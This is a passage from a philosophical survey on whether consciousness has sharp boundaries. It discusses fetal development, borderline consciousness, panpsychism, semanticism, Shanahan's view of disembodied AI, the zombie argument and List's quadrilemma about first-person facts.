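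Albantakis and colleagues make the more distinctive prediction that a silent neuron contributes to experience as long as it *could* fire, so disabling it would change the experience even if the brain's activity stayed the same. The same consequence, that idle parts matter to experience, made Maudlin's machine Olympia awkward for functionalists, but here an experiment might check it. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans for testing both theories in mice and non-human primates. If disabling silent neurons did change what an animal perceived, most rival theories would have trouble explaining it, though idle parts might still matter only in living brains.

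## Whether there is a fact of the matter at the boundary

A workspace can be larger or smaller, a system can integrate more or less information, and a creature can represent its own states in more or less detail. Any definition that relies on these properties has to deal with systems that have only a little of them. The series of imaginary creatures from a bacterium to an adult showed that ordinary beliefs about these cases conflict, and human development during pregnancy is a real series of the same kind.

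Four claims produce the conflict:

1. Some systems are conscious and some are not.
2. A chain of tiny physical steps leads from a system that is not conscious to one that is.
3. No tiny physical step turns a system that is not conscious into one that is.
4. Every system either is conscious or is not, so consciousness has no borderline cases.

### From a fertilised egg to a newborn

Suppose that a fertilised egg is not conscious and a newborn baby is. About 38 weeks, or 23 million seconds, separate them. Let e₀ be the fertilised egg, e₁ the same organism a second later, and so on. Since e₀ is not conscious, claim 3 rules out e₁ being conscious, so claim 4 implies that e₁ is not conscious. The same reasoning then applies to e₂, and after 23 million repetitions it implies that the newborn is not conscious, which contradicts the starting assumption. The series can use milliseconds if too much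 happens in a second, and it can continue to a five-year-old if newborns are not conscious.

Bodies grow gradually, so claim 2 is hard to deny. That leaves the other three.

Claim 4 could be true even if consciousness comes in degrees, because a thing can come in degrees without having borderline cases. Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies*, compares consciousness to a light, which may be bright or dim but is on if it gives out any light at all. The word "bent" is similar, since one rod can be more bent than another, but even a slight bend makes a rod bent. *The Gradability of 'Conscious'* argues that "conscious" sometimes works this way. If so, a fetus's experience could grow steadily richer for months and still have begun at a precise moment.

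In a borderline case of consciousness, it would be neither true nor false that someone was having any experience, even a confused one. Vague or muddled experiences are therefore not borderline cases. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, points out that someone can picture a speckled hen without picturing any particular number of speckles. That person is definitely having an experience, though its content is indefinite, and so is someone who wakes up and doesn't yet know where they are.

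### A sharp line

Someone who rejects claim 3 thinks that there is a first moment of consciousness in every pregnancy, whether or not anyone could detect it. Simon's argument for this view starts from how people recognise borderline cases. Among European men, someone who is 5 feet 10 inches tall is a borderline case of "tall", and anyone who has fully mastered the word can see why on learning his height. Simon calls a description like "5 feet 10" a positive characterisation, because it shows what makes the case borderline and doesn't just say that it is. His argument then goes roughly as follows:

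1. Every borderline case of a word has a positive characterisation.
2. Zombies are conceivable. So even a complete physical description, together with all the rules for using the word "conscious", doesn't allow us to work out that anything is not definitely a zombie.
3. A positive characterisation of a borderline case of "conscious" would allow us to work this out, since a borderline case is not definitely a zombie.
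4. So no physical description can be a positive characterisation of such a case.
5. No description in terms of experience can be one either.
6. So "conscious" has no borderline cases.

Simon supports the fifth step by examining possible borderline cases. For example, a person in an experiment might hear quieter and quieter sounds until they are unsure whether they heard anything. That could be a borderline case, or the person could have stopped hearing the sounds at a precise moment without knowing when. Simon admits that he has no general principle for ruling out every such description.

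Simon accepts that people can use a word correctly without knowing which cases are borderline. If "water" refers to whatever substance actually fills our lakes, a glass containing 75% water and 25% of a lookalike chemical may be a borderline case, even though nobody could tell by looking. A materialist could challenge the second step by saying that "conscious" similarly refers to some brain process that nobody has identified yet, and that a partly developed version of the process is a borderline case. Simon thinks the conceivability of zombies shows that no rules of usage connect the word to physical processes in this way. But a materialist may think zombies are conceivable only because we don't yet know what the word refers to. Simon makes an exception for Russellian monism, the view that consciousness depends on an inner nature of matter that physics doesn't describe. If people had concepts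 for this inner nature, they might be able to describe borderline cases.

The philosopher Michael Antony had already defended a similar conclusion in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?*. As Schwitzgebel describes the argument, people who understand "bald" can imagine a series of men with less and less hair, but consciousness has no comparable feature to vary. A point of view doesn't qualify, because anything that has one is already conscious. The number of active neurons doesn't qualify either, because dualists and materialists share the concept of consciousness but disagree about how neurons relate to it.

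A sharp line between conscious and non-conscious states is a problem for anyone who thinks that consciousness is physical. Antony (2006) argues in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* that if our concept of a conscious state is sharp, and correctly so, then common versions of functionalism and of the identity theory, which says that conscious states are brain states, are false. For example, there can be borderline cases of a workspace broadcasting information widely enough to count as global. If there can't be borderline cases of being conscious, then consciousness can't simply be global broadcasting.

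Schwitzgebel adds biological evidence against a sharp boundary. When water freezes, many of its properties change together, so that the surface can suddenly support a coin, for example. Nobody has found a moment in the development of a fetus or infant when brain activity and behaviour are transformed in this way, and even birth takes time. People fall asleep and go under anaesthetic through a variety of intermediate states, and sleepers sometimes report dreams from outside the stage of sleep in which most long dreams occur. The line could still be sharp if consciousness appeared suddenly while memory, attention and behaviour hardly changed, but then consciousness would make very little difference to anything a creature does. Even freezing takes a fraction of a second, so a perfectly sharp line would have to be sharper than almost any process in the brain.

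Alternatively, the first experience might be extremely faint. Schwitzgebel compares this to owning a single penny, which is different from owning nothing but has almost no practical effect. He objects that it is hard to find a creature with so little consciousness. A lizard's eyes and brain process a detailed scene, so if it has any visual experience, it presumably sees more than a small grey dot. The same goes for ants and snails. Chalmers extended this reasoning to thermostats, which brought him close to saying that everything is conscious.

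This objection also applies somewhat to the fetus, since its brain is already complicated by the time most people would expect it to be conscious. But a complicated system can produce something simple. An old television had hundreds of parts, yet its picture shrank to a single dot when someone switched it off. So consciousness could still begin very faintly, though nothing in biology indicates when that would happen.

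Some philosophers think that every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can know, so that losing one particular hair makes a man bald. They will reject claim 3 for consciousness too. But their reason applies to every vague word, so it doesn't support the idea that consciousness is special in being either present or absent.

### Tye's compromise

In 2021 the philosopher Michael Tye tried to reconcile the two sides of the dispute, accepting both that any physical basis for human consciousness would have borderline cases and that borderline consciousness makes no sense. *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, a review of Tye's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes his solution. The simplest particles of matter all have a basic property that he calls consciousness*, which has no content and no borderline cases. When particles form a brain state that represents something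 and is ready to guide action and reasoning, the state acquires consciousness* from them. Rocks have no such states, so a rock isn't conscious even though its particles are conscious*. Tye compares this to a play, which may not be elegant as a whole even if each of its acts is.

However, a brain state can be a borderline case of being ready to guide action. Suppose a fetus's brain is in such a borderline state at some point. If it is then indeterminate whether consciousness* passes from the particles to the state, the fetus is a borderline case of consciousness, which Tye found inconceivable. If consciousness* passes at some exact moment, that moment seems as arbitrary as the sharp lines he rejected. The review objects to this arbitrariness, while Schwitzgebel reads Tye as allowing that it may be indeterminate whether an animal is conscious. Tye has a problem on either reading, and he has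 also had to add a new fundamental property to all matter.

### Borderline consciousness

Schwitzgebel rejects claim 4 because he thinks the alternatives (a sharp line, consciousness everywhere or consciousness nowhere) are all worse for anyone who expects consciousness to have an ordinary biological or functional basis. On his view, there is a period between the egg and the newborn when it is neither true nor false that the fetus has experiences.

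The borderline period is usually thought to have no exact beginning either. If it had one, there would be a first second at which the fetus became a borderline case, and the problem would only have moved. Logicians disagree about how to make sense of a period with no exact beginning, but they have the same disagreement about "bald" and "green", and hardly anyone concludes that baldness starts with the loss of a particular hair.

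The more serious difficulty is that nobody seems able to imagine borderline consciousness. In a 2009 blog post, *One reason I'm worried about my concept*, Schwitzgebel found it easy to picture a man going bald or a bottle hanging half out of a backpack, but at the time he couldn't understand how it could be vague whether a creature has experiences. When we try to imagine what a half-conscious snail feels, we imagine it feeling something, which would make it conscious.

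By 2023 he had come to think that this was unreasonable to attempt, because it amounts to asking what it is definitely like to be in a state that there isn't definitely anything it is like to be in. He compares people who make this demand to a schoolchild who rejects the square root of −1 because nobody can hold 3i pebbles. The number doesn't fit the child's way of picturing numbers, but it involves no contradiction. The review of Tye's book offers a related explanation. According to Nagel, we imagine an experience from the inside by putting ourselves into a similar state. Trying to imagine a borderline experience this way would therefore produce, at best, something that was only borderline conscious.

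These replies explain why we would find borderline consciousness unimaginable even if it existed, but they don't show that it exists. The argument that it does depends on consciousness having a graded physical basis, and Simon and Antony could doubt that premise because it leads to borderline consciousness. Still, intuitions that a boundary is sharp have been wrong before. In the nineteenth century, many people would have said that nothing could be a borderline case of life, because a thing either has a vital force or doesn't. Biologists later abandoned the idea of a vital force, and it no longer seems strange to call a virus a borderline case. Tye rejects the comparison because he thinks it would be absurd to deny that experience exists, as it wasn't for the vital force. But someone who thinks that consciousness is vague can accept that experience exists and deny only that it is something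 extra that is either wholly present or wholly absent.

If there are borderline cases, fetuses may not be the only ones. Schwitzgebel suggests that others might include snails, the moments between dreamless sleep and waking, and hearing a refrigerator's hum without attending to it. People usually see an image shown for 200 milliseconds before another replaces it, and usually don't see one shown for 30 milliseconds. At durations in between, they are often unsure, and perhaps there is sometimes no fact about whether they saw it. *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* makes the same suggestion about AI systems in which information reaches only part of a workspace.

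### Vague in what way?

The philosopher David Papineau also thinks there may be no fact about whether some systems are conscious, but for a different reason. Schwitzgebel quotes his example of a traditional Inuit word for whale oil. Traders introduced a petroleum product that looked and worked just like whale oil. The word applied to this product if the word meant anything that looked and worked that way, but not if it meant only oil from whales. The earlier use of the word probably didn't settle which meaning it had.

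Papineau thinks that "conscious" may similarly fail to single out either a kind of brain activity or a kind of organisation, since the two always occur together in humans. There might then be no answer to whether a silicon copy of a person was conscious. The copy would have all of the organisation and none of the brain activity, so it wouldn't be a borderline case in the way a half-bald man is. Papineau thinks the vagueness would be in our concept, not in how things were for the copy itself.

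That last claim is hard to defend. If there is a definite way things are for the copy, then there is something it is like to be the copy, so it is conscious. Papineau might answer that "a way things are for it" is as unclear as "conscious", but then it is hard to say what is definite about the copy beyond its physical workings.

Schwitzgebel hopes that the obvious feature people notice in their experiences is a single property with borderline cases. That would suit objectivity better than Papineau's view, because two doctors who knew everything about a fetus could agree that it was a borderline case, regardless of who they were. On Papineau's view, such doctors might disagree about whether a silicon patient was conscious without either being mistaken.

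### Consciousness everywhere

If everything is conscious, as panpsychists believe, then the fertilised egg is conscious too. Claim 1 is then false, and there is no need for a first moment of consciousness. The philosopher Philip Goff accepts panpsychism partly because it avoids borderline consciousness, which he finds unacceptable.

Even if each electron has a minute experience, a pregnant woman who asks when her fetus becomes conscious still needs to know when there is a further subject, the fetus, with experiences of its own. Schwitzgebel argues that if some collections of particles form a conscious subject and others don't, panpsychists must still say whether the line between them is sharp or blurred. They can avoid this choice by saying that every collection forms a subject, however scattered its members are. Each particle in your body would then belong to something like 10 to the power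 of 10⁷⁹ conscious subjects, including one that consists of that particle, a grain of sand in the Sahara and part of a distant star.

The philosopher Luke Roelofs comes close to accepting this result. Roelofs calls the subjects that people ordinarily recognise, such as humans and dogs, "intelligent subjects", and agrees that this term is vague. This position is consistent, but most people who ask whether a fetus is conscious want to know about something much closer to Roelofs's "intelligent subject", so the same puzzle arises for that term.

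Panpsychists also have to explain how small subjects combine into a large one. The psychologist William James gave the classic illustration in 1890. If twelve men each think hard about one word of a twelve-word sentence, nobody is thinking of the whole sentence, however close together they stand. If a brain is made of trillions of tiny subjects, it is similarly unclear why there should also be a single person who feels a toothache. Panpsychists can reply that materialists have an even harder task, since they have to explain how experience arises from particles that have none. But a theory that introduces conscious particles to explain human experience isn't much use until it explains how those particles make up a conscious human.

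Claim 1 would also be false if nothing were conscious, which is what illusionists say about phenomenal consciousness. Schwitzgebel points out that illusionists still face the puzzle, because they accept that his examples of consciousness share some feature, and we can ask whether a fetus acquires that feature at an exact moment.

### Anthis's semanticism

Anthis also denies that consciousness exists, but means something different from what the illusionists mean. Semanticism, as Anthis calls the view, comes from a clash between how people define "conscious" and how they use it:

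1. Consider the common definitions of consciousness, such as "what it is like" to be something, along with ordinary uses of the word, such as asking whether a computer program is conscious.
2. All the common definitions are imprecise.
3. The ordinary uses imply precision.
4. So the definitions are inconsistent with the uses.
5. For a property to exist, someone with all the relevant knowledge and power would have to be able to sort every entity precisely by whether, and how far, it has the property.
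6. So consciousness does not exist.

The fifth step defines existence in an unusual way. Anthis also gives a weaker version, which requires only that such a being could sort the vast majority of entities, and he thinks the argument works with either. The reference to unlimited knowledge separates semanticism from the familiar worry that we can't see into other minds. For example, nobody on Earth can find out whether a blue moon now orbits some planet in the Andromeda galaxy, because the light will take millions of years to arrive, but we know what would make the answer yes. Anthis thinks we don't know even that much about the AI system whose engineers understood it completely.

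Anthis accepts that people have toothaches. The argument relies on a distinction between two uses of the word "consciousness". In what Anthis calls consciousness-as-self-reference, a person attends to an experience and uses the word to mean *this*. Anthis is willing to treat that as a basic fact. In consciousness-as-property, someone asks whether a bee, a computer program or another person is conscious, which assumes a general category that things either belong to or don't. Anthis says introspection can't show that this category exists, because nobody introspects anyone else's mind.

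A realist can accept the distinction and reject the conclusion Anthis draws from it. When I attend to a pain, I notice that it is there and what kind of thing it is, so it seems to make sense to ask whether anyone else has something of that kind. Anthis replies that my self-reference and yours belong to a common category only because similar processes produced them. If so, we choose how similar the processes have to be. But most people who believe that their child's earache hurts don't think they are choosing anything.

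### Would wetness and baldness exist?

An obvious objection to the fifth step is that almost nothing would pass the test. Wetness and baldness wouldn't exist, because raincoats can be slightly damp and men can have thinning hair, and even a being that knew everything couldn't sort all raincoats precisely into wet and not wet, or all men into bald and not bald.

Anthis accepts that in everyday speech we use words like "wet" and "bald" for loose clusters of similar things, without supposing that there is a hidden fact about every case. Anthis doesn't mind people using "conscious" in the same way, and objects only when they treat the question of whether a program or a virus is conscious as if there were an answer to discover.

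This reply makes the conclusion much less dramatic. If consciousness fails to exist only in the sense that baldness does, Schwitzgebel could agree with most of the conclusion. A completely hairless man is bald, whatever anyone decides, and an awake adult may be just as definitely conscious. Anthis suggests as much by saying that the same argument would work if we replaced "Does consciousness exist?" with "Is consciousness vaguer than we make it out to be?"

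Anthis also makes a stronger claim, that the common definitions don't allow us to classify anything except ourselves. Everyone knows that baldness depends on hair, and an all-knowing being could arrange all men in order and point to the doubtful cases in the middle. But people don't agree on what an ordering for consciousness should be based on. The comparison with baldness therefore supports the mild claim about blurred edges but does little for the stronger one.

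The stronger claim depends on the second step, and on whether an imprecise definition can pick out a precise property. People had no exact definition of gold before chemists discovered what it was, but someone who sold iron pyrites as gold was still wrong. Anthis thinks discoveries like this involve more choice than people suppose. "Star" once covered every small bright thing in the night sky, including Venus. After astronomers learned what these objects were, they decided to narrow the definition to exclude planets and comets.

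Both kinds of case occur, and it isn't clear in advance which one consciousness resembles. The history of "conscious" may look like that of "gold" if headaches, dreams and mental images turn out to share one striking feature in the brain, or more like that of "star" if they share a dozen features that don't always occur together in other creatures. So an omniscient being might be able to sort most entities into conscious and not conscious, and the sixth step goes beyond what anyone knows.

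The third step is also doubtful. "Is my uncle bald?" has the same form as "Is this program conscious?", and people can ask it without assuming that it has a precise answer. Anthis is right that people expect a precise answer about the program, but they could be wrong about that even if consciousness is real.

Finally, someone might object that Anthis's argument also applies to the word "exist", which is imprecise. Anthis finds this objection the most appealing and is happy to say instead that there is no definite answer to whether consciousness exists. Either way, Anthis advises people to stop looking for the right answer and choose a better definition.

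### Choosing what to call conscious

Brian Tomasik reaches a similar position by comparing "conscious" with "table". In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, he treats each word as a label for a cluster of similar things. A wooden table with four legs is near the centre of its cluster, while a flat rock at a picnic is further out. An atom has mass, as a table does, but the resemblance is too slight to matter. For him, asking whether an insect is conscious means asking how far it is from the centre of the "conscious" cluster, and whether that is near enough for us to use the word.

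Some people answer that they can define consciousness by attending to a pain and saying "this". Tomasik replies that pointing works for electrons because they are all exactly alike, whereas no two minds are. If "this" means precisely my present state, nobody else is conscious, and if it also covers similar states, we have to say which similarities count. That is a difficulty for definitions by pointing, but it doesn't show that which similarities count is up to us. As in the example of the koala, the nature of the thing might determine that.

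Tomasik proposes defining conscious emotions as the physical processes that he cares about morally. He might decide, for instance, to care about any process in which a creature monitors its own damage signals. Whether insects do this would then be an ordinary factual question. He compares consciousness to justice, where people have to choose a standard before they can measure a society against it.

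Shanahan, a computer scientist who draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, thinks even searching for a definition is a mistake. Wittgenstein tried to remove philosophical puzzles by looking at how people actually use words. We learn to talk about pain and awareness by living alongside other people and animals, and Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, sees no hidden inner fact that this talk might fail to capture. If we met a very strange new creature, we would spend time with it, study how it worked and talk about it as a society. He hopes we would eventually agree on how to speak about it and treat it, and thinks there would then be nothing left to find out.

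Shanahan's main example is an AI system that holds conversations but has no body. When it says "I", the word might refer to the trained model, to the program running in a data centre, to the part of it that serves one user, or to a single conversation. These can be separated in ways that a human self can't, since one can copy a conversation, edit it and continue it with a different model. Shanahan concludes that there is no ultimate subject whose consciousness we could ask about, so the best we can hope for is a convention that people find satisfying.

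He is describing early 2024 systems that had no memory across conversations and couldn't use tools, so his conclusion may apply less well to systems that have both. The existence of several possible subjects also falls well short of showing that there is no right answer. If a question is unclear because "it" could refer to four things, we can ask the question about each of them.

Shanahan's most surprising claim is that the concept of consciousness simply doesn't apply to entities whose behaviour is as complex as ours but completely inscrutable. Block's very slow aliens seemed motionless until someone made time-lapse films of their conversations, and it would be odd to say that the word "conscious" began to apply to them when they were filmed. Shanahan can answer that they were never inscrutable, because someone could always have made the film. But then whether the concept applies depends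 on what an observer *could* find out about the aliens, and so on facts about them that hold before anyone has agreed on anything.

### Whose suffering counts

Even if people decide where the boundary is, scientists still have plenty to discover. Anthis separates the factual question of which mental capacities a creature has from the choice of which capacities to include in consciousness. Experiments suggest that honeybees have mood-like states. Anthis would include such states, along with learning from reward and punishment, goal-directed behaviour, complexity and integration. On this view, saying that a program has a 10% chance of being conscious is incoherent until someone makes the definition more precise, but one could still think it has a 10% chance of having mood-like states.

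Anthis expects people who accept that consciousness is not a hidden property to care more about insects and simple AI systems. Someone who believes in a hidden property will look for indirect evidence of it, and may count an animal's appearance or evolutionary distance from humans against it. Without that belief, there is less reason to consider either. If an insect learns, pursues goals and has moods, anyone who wants to exclude it has to name a capacity it lacks and explain why that capacity matters.

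People might instead choose a definition that suits them. Farmers who raise insects and companies that sell AI systems would have reasons to prefer a narrow one, and the beings most affected would have no say. Anthis also thinks semanticism makes humanity less likely to converge on one morality, because nobody could discover which beings are conscious and use that as a shared standard. Anthis takes this as a reason to be less optimistic about the far future and so to give somewhat less priority to preventing human extinction.

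A more basic problem with Tomasik's proposal is that most people care about an insect's injury only if it hurts the insect. If whether it hurts depends on whether they care, they can't use either question to answer the other. Gough, in *Phenomenal consciousness and moral status*, defends a related view, on which a being's moral status partly determines whether it is conscious, and recommends it as a way of working out which systems are conscious. It could help where we already know how a being deserves to be treated, but with insects and AI systems, people hoped to work that out from facts about consciousness.

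Tomasik answers that everyone has to choose what to care about anyway. Even if there were a special particle of pain, its existence wouldn't make anyone care about it. This is a fair point about values, but it doesn't make the facts a matter of choice as well. Patients given a drug that prevents movement are sometimes awake during surgery without the surgeons knowing. If a hospital defined consciousness in a way that excluded these patients, the operation would still hurt them just as much.

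Anthis could agree, because the patient can refer to the pain as *this* even if nobody else knows about it. The disagreement is about creatures that will never be able to tell us. If consciousness is definite except in borderline cases, we are free to choose only in those cases, much as a country can set the age of adulthood at 18 or 21 but can't make a five-year-old an adult by passing a law. For a semanticist, only people's other values limit what they may decide about a lobster.

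## First-person facts and objective descriptions

If the semanticists are right, then once biologists know everything a lobster can do and how its body does it, there is nothing left to discover about whether it is conscious. Most people will think they could still ask whether the lobster feels anything. The same question seems to arise for any definition in physical terms. Suppose we define consciousness as the broadcasting of information from a shared workspace, and biologists find such a workspace in lobsters. We can accept the finding and still wonder whether there is anything it is like to be a lobster. By contrast, someone who learned that a lobster has an organ that pumps its blood but still asked whether it has a heart wouldn't know what "heart" meant.

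Chalmers (2002) argues in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* that the question would remain however much physics and biology we put into the definition. If he is right, the problem is not specific to the workspace definition.

### Structure and function

The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Physical descriptions tell us only about structure and dynamics, meaning how things are arranged, how they affect one another and how they change.
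2. From truths about structure and dynamics, we can deduce only more truths of the same kind.
3. Truths about consciousness are not truths about structure and dynamics.
4. So we can't deduce truths about consciousness from any physical description.

Even mass and charge fit the first claim, since physics describes charge only by how charged particles behave. Deductions from physics can be surprising, as when the arrangement of the molecules in ice explains why it floats. But floating is still a matter of where things are and how they move.

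The philosopher Frank Jackson's story about Mary supports the third claim. Mary is a neuroscientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she finally sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn something new about what it is like to see red. If so, her complete physical knowledge left something out. Some materialists reply that she gains only an ability, such as recognising red, or a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew.

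Other critics say that people once thought life couldn't be physical either. Chalmers replies in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* that vitalists doubted whether a mere physical system could grow, adapt and reproduce. Those are functions, and biologists explained them. Nobody who accepted the explanation went on to ask why a system that did all this was also alive.

This shows that consciousness differs from the earlier cases, but it doesn't show that the third claim is true. Many functionalists and illusionists deny that claim because they think there is nothing to explain beyond what a system does, including its claims that there is something more. Chalmers replies that experience is one of the things a theory has to explain, not something we posit to explain behaviour. He admits that the debate usually comes down to intuition at this point.

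The argument also has a technical problem. Chalmers counts truths about space as structural, but he defines spatial words by the experiences that things in space cause. If "round" means roughly "whatever normally causes experiences of roundness", then a statement about a round object implies something about experience. Daniel Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers conclude that the argument fails for this trivial reason. Roelofs replies in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space* that a small, well-motivated change to the premise avoids the problem.

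### The zombie argument

Chalmers's best-known argument starts from zombies, which are physically identical to people but have no experiences. Let P be the complete physical truth about the universe, and let Q be some truth about experience, such as the fact that a certain patient is in pain.

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, materialism is false.
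4. So materialism is false.

The third premise follows from what materialists believe. In *The first-personal argument against physicalism*, Christian List (2023) explains their view with David Lewis's example of a picture made of printed dots. The positions of the dots fix the picture, so nobody could turn a triangle into a circle without changing any dots. Materialists think that the physical facts fix everything else in the same way. If P could be true without Q, they are wrong. The argument requires only that zombies could have existed under different laws of nature, even if ours rule them out.

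The other premises are more doubtful. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that people who claim to conceive of zombies are mistaken. List adds a mathematical example, Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone who has seen neither a proof nor a counterexample can conceive of it being false, but if it is true, it could not have been false.

"Conceivable" therefore can't just mean that nobody has noticed a contradiction yet. If it means that even a perfect reasoner would never find one, the second premise is more plausible, but it becomes harder to know that zombies are conceivable, because facts about experience might follow from physics by reasoning that is still beyond us. Chalmers answers that better reasoning about structure would only produce more conclusions about structure. So the zombie argument relies on the structure-and-function argument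 more than it first appears to.

### Two concepts for one property

Many materialists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. They compare consciousness to water. Before modern chemistry, people could conceive of water being something other than H2O, and thinking about the concept of water would not have corrected them. But the concepts of water and H2O refer to the same substance, so nothing could be water without being H2O.

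Similarly, "pain" and the scientific name of some brain process might be two concepts for one property. We could then imagine the brain process without the pain, and wonder whether a lobster with that process feels anything, even though neither can occur without the other. This would explain, without positing anything non-physical, why physical definitions leave a question open.

Chalmers objects that the facts about water follow from physics. A perfect reasoner who knew where every particle was could work out that H2O is the clear liquid that fills lakes and that people drink. Anyone with the concept of water could then conclude that water is H2O. That is why we can't conceive of a universe physically identical to ours that contains no water. Geneticists likewise inferred that genes are made of DNA by showing that DNA does what genes do. But even a perfect reasoner with the concept of pain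 apparently couldn't deduce from physics that pain is a certain brain process. The materialist has to add this identity as an unexplained extra, and he points out that the only unexplained principles elsewhere in science are fundamental laws.

Chalmers also argues that calling zombies impossible doesn't rule out the situation people imagine. Someone who imagines that water isn't H2O is imagining a possible universe in which a different chemical fills the lakes, and their only mistake is calling that chemical "water". We can't redescribe the zombie universe in this way, because whatever feels like pain is pain, whereas a liquid can seem like water without being water. The only exception he sees is that a universe might share the structure of ours but lack the inner nature of our matter, which leads to Russellian monism.

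Some materialists, including Brian Loar, reply that we apply concepts of experience by recognising a feeling when we have it, so these concepts have no connection in our thinking with the concepts of physics, even if both refer to the same thing. Chalmers thinks that this explanation works for other things we recognise, but only because their appearance is separate from what they are. He thinks a pain has no such separate appearance.

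Neither materialism nor dualism clearly explains consciousness better. Materialists don't explain why consciousness is identical to a physical process, just as dualists don't explain the law that they say connects the two, though materialism assumes less about what exists. The comparison with water therefore shows that an open question doesn't prove that consciousness is non-physical, but it doesn't help us find the right identity. If pain is a certain brain process, a definition that mentions that process would be objective, and biologists could apply it to a lobster. But they couldn't confirm from the physical facts alone that the definition was right.

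### Four claims that cannot all be true

Materialists and dualists disagree about what the world contains, but they both try to describe it from no particular point of view. List (2024), in *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness*, argues that anyone who does this has to give up one of four plausible claims:

- *First-person realism*: for every conscious subject, there are first-person facts, such as the fact that *I* am in pain. A first-person fact holds from that subject's perspective and not from everyone's.
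- *Non-solipsism*: there is more than one conscious subject.
- *Non-fragmentation*: all the facts that hold in a world can hold together.
- *One world*: reality consists of one world, not many.

To derive a contradiction, take two people, Christian and John, whose total conscious states at noon are different. Let X be Christian's state, including everything he sees, hears and feels, and let Y be John's.

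1. By non-solipsism, Christian and John can both be real subjects.
2. By first-person realism, there is a fact for Christian that *I am in total state X*, and a fact for John that *I am in total state Y*.
3. Nobody can be in two different total states at once, so these facts can't hold together from any perspective.
4. By one world, both facts belong to the same world.
5. By non-fragmentation, all the facts in that world can hold together, which contradicts step 3.

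The states have to be total because partial ones may be compatible. For instance, Christian can see a computer screen and a desk at the same time. Any three of the four claims are consistent, so giving up any one of them removes the inconsistency.

### What each way out costs

Caspar Hare gives up non-solipsism. According to his "egocentric presentism", only my own experiences are *present*. Other people can be in pain in the sense that they function as people in pain do, but their pain is not present. Hare accepts the strange consequence that creatures lived and died for millions of years without any present experiences until Caspar Hare, an otherwise unexceptional person, was born. The view is consistent, and no experiment could refute it. But John could hold the same view about his own experiences, and there would be no neutral reason to prefer either version.

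Kit Fine describes a view that gives up non-fragmentation, and Martin Lipman leans towards it. On this view, the world contains both Christian's facts and John's. Each person's facts form a coherent fragment, but the fragments are incoherent when combined. DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, compare such a world to a postmodern novel that contradicts itself. The incoherence is a serious drawback, because standard logic and probability theory rely on possible worlds being coherent. It would also be odd to insist on a consistent definition of consciousness and then apply it to an inconsistent world.

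In *The many-worlds theory of consciousness*, List (2022) tentatively prefers to give up the assumption that there is only one world. The theory gives each subject a separate world, written as a pair ⟨w, p⟩. The first element, w, contains all the third-person facts, such as where the planets are and what every brain is doing, and p is the subject's entire perspective on w. If Christian's world is ⟨w, p⟩ and John's is ⟨w, q⟩, the two worlds share every objective fact and differ only in facts that depend on perspective. Both worlds are real, but each is present only to its own subject. On this theory, another world comes into existence whenever a new conscious being does.

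Each of these worlds is coherent, but it is hard to see how they fit together. List locates John's experiences in John's world and not in Christian's. Christian's world would then contain facts about John's brain and behaviour, but not the fact that John is in pain. This is hard to reconcile with the quadrilemma, in which "John is in state Y" is a third-person fact that holds for everyone. It would also be bad for objectivity, because no scientist's world would contain a fact about whether a snail is conscious.

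Positing many worlds may not even solve the original problem. A complete description of all of them would include the facts that Christian's world is present to Christian and John's is present to John, but it would still leave out which one is mine, and that omission was the reason for giving up a single world.

DeBrota and List identify another way to avoid the contradiction while keeping a single coherent world, which is to say that first-person facts hold only relative to a subject. "I am in state X" is then true relative to Christian and false relative to John, just as a hill can be on one walker's left and another's right. They object that it is true for everyone that "I am in state X" holds relative to Christian, so the relative facts also leave out which person I am. Fine adds that if the facts are relative to a "subject" outside the world, it is barely intelligible what that subject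 could be.

They also suggest that giving up the idea of an objective world would seem less ad hoc if physics, too, gave reasons to doubt it. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, a measurement result is a fact only relative to a particular physical system, or different observers have different worlds. But many physicists reject the assumptions behind these interpretations, so this parallel offers only limited support.

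### Is there a fact about who I am?

The most popular response is to deny first-person realism. When Christian says "I am in state X", he expresses the fact that Christian is in state X. He has a way of thinking about this fact that John doesn't have, but there is no additional fact. Materialists generally take this view, and List points out that standard dualists must take it too, because they believe in one coherent world with many subjects.

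List replies that the two facts can't be the same, because only one of them changes with perspective. "Christian is in state X" is as true for John as for Christian, but "I am in state X" is true only for Christian. Nagel argued similarly in 1965 that a complete impersonal description of the world would include everything Thomas Nagel thinks and feels, but not the fact he expresses by saying "I am Thomas Nagel." David Lewis imagined two gods on different mountains who know every objective fact about their world, though neither knows which god he is.

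Suppose a shopper sees someone with an open bag on a security screen, then realises, "That's me!" and closes the bag. The shopper has learned something important, but already knew that the person on the screen had an open bag. The comparison with water suggests that the shopper has only found a new way to think about that person. "I" and "the person on the screen" are two concepts for one person, as "water" and "H2O" are two concepts for one substance. Lewis himself used the gods to argue for a theory of what people believe, not for extra facts in the world.

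In his reply, List assumes that facts themselves change with perspective, not just our ways of representing them. His opponents deny this, and he says that they don't genuinely accept first-person realism. That is fair, but it makes first-person realism much less obvious than it first seemed. Nearly everyone believes that Christian and John both have experiences, but it is far less clear that reality contains a further fact about which of them is me. A definition of consciousness can therefore leave out such a fact without violating a firm intuition.

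### "Here" and "now"

List's reply might also prove too much, because the same reasoning would apply to places. "It is raining here" may be true in London and false in Munich, and a complete weather map of Europe doesn't show where *here* is. There would then be "here-facts" that vary from place to place. Since it can't be both raining here and not raining here, we would have to conclude that reality is incoherent or that London and Munich are in different worlds. Most people would say instead that "here" refers to a place and doesn't add any facts to those on the map.

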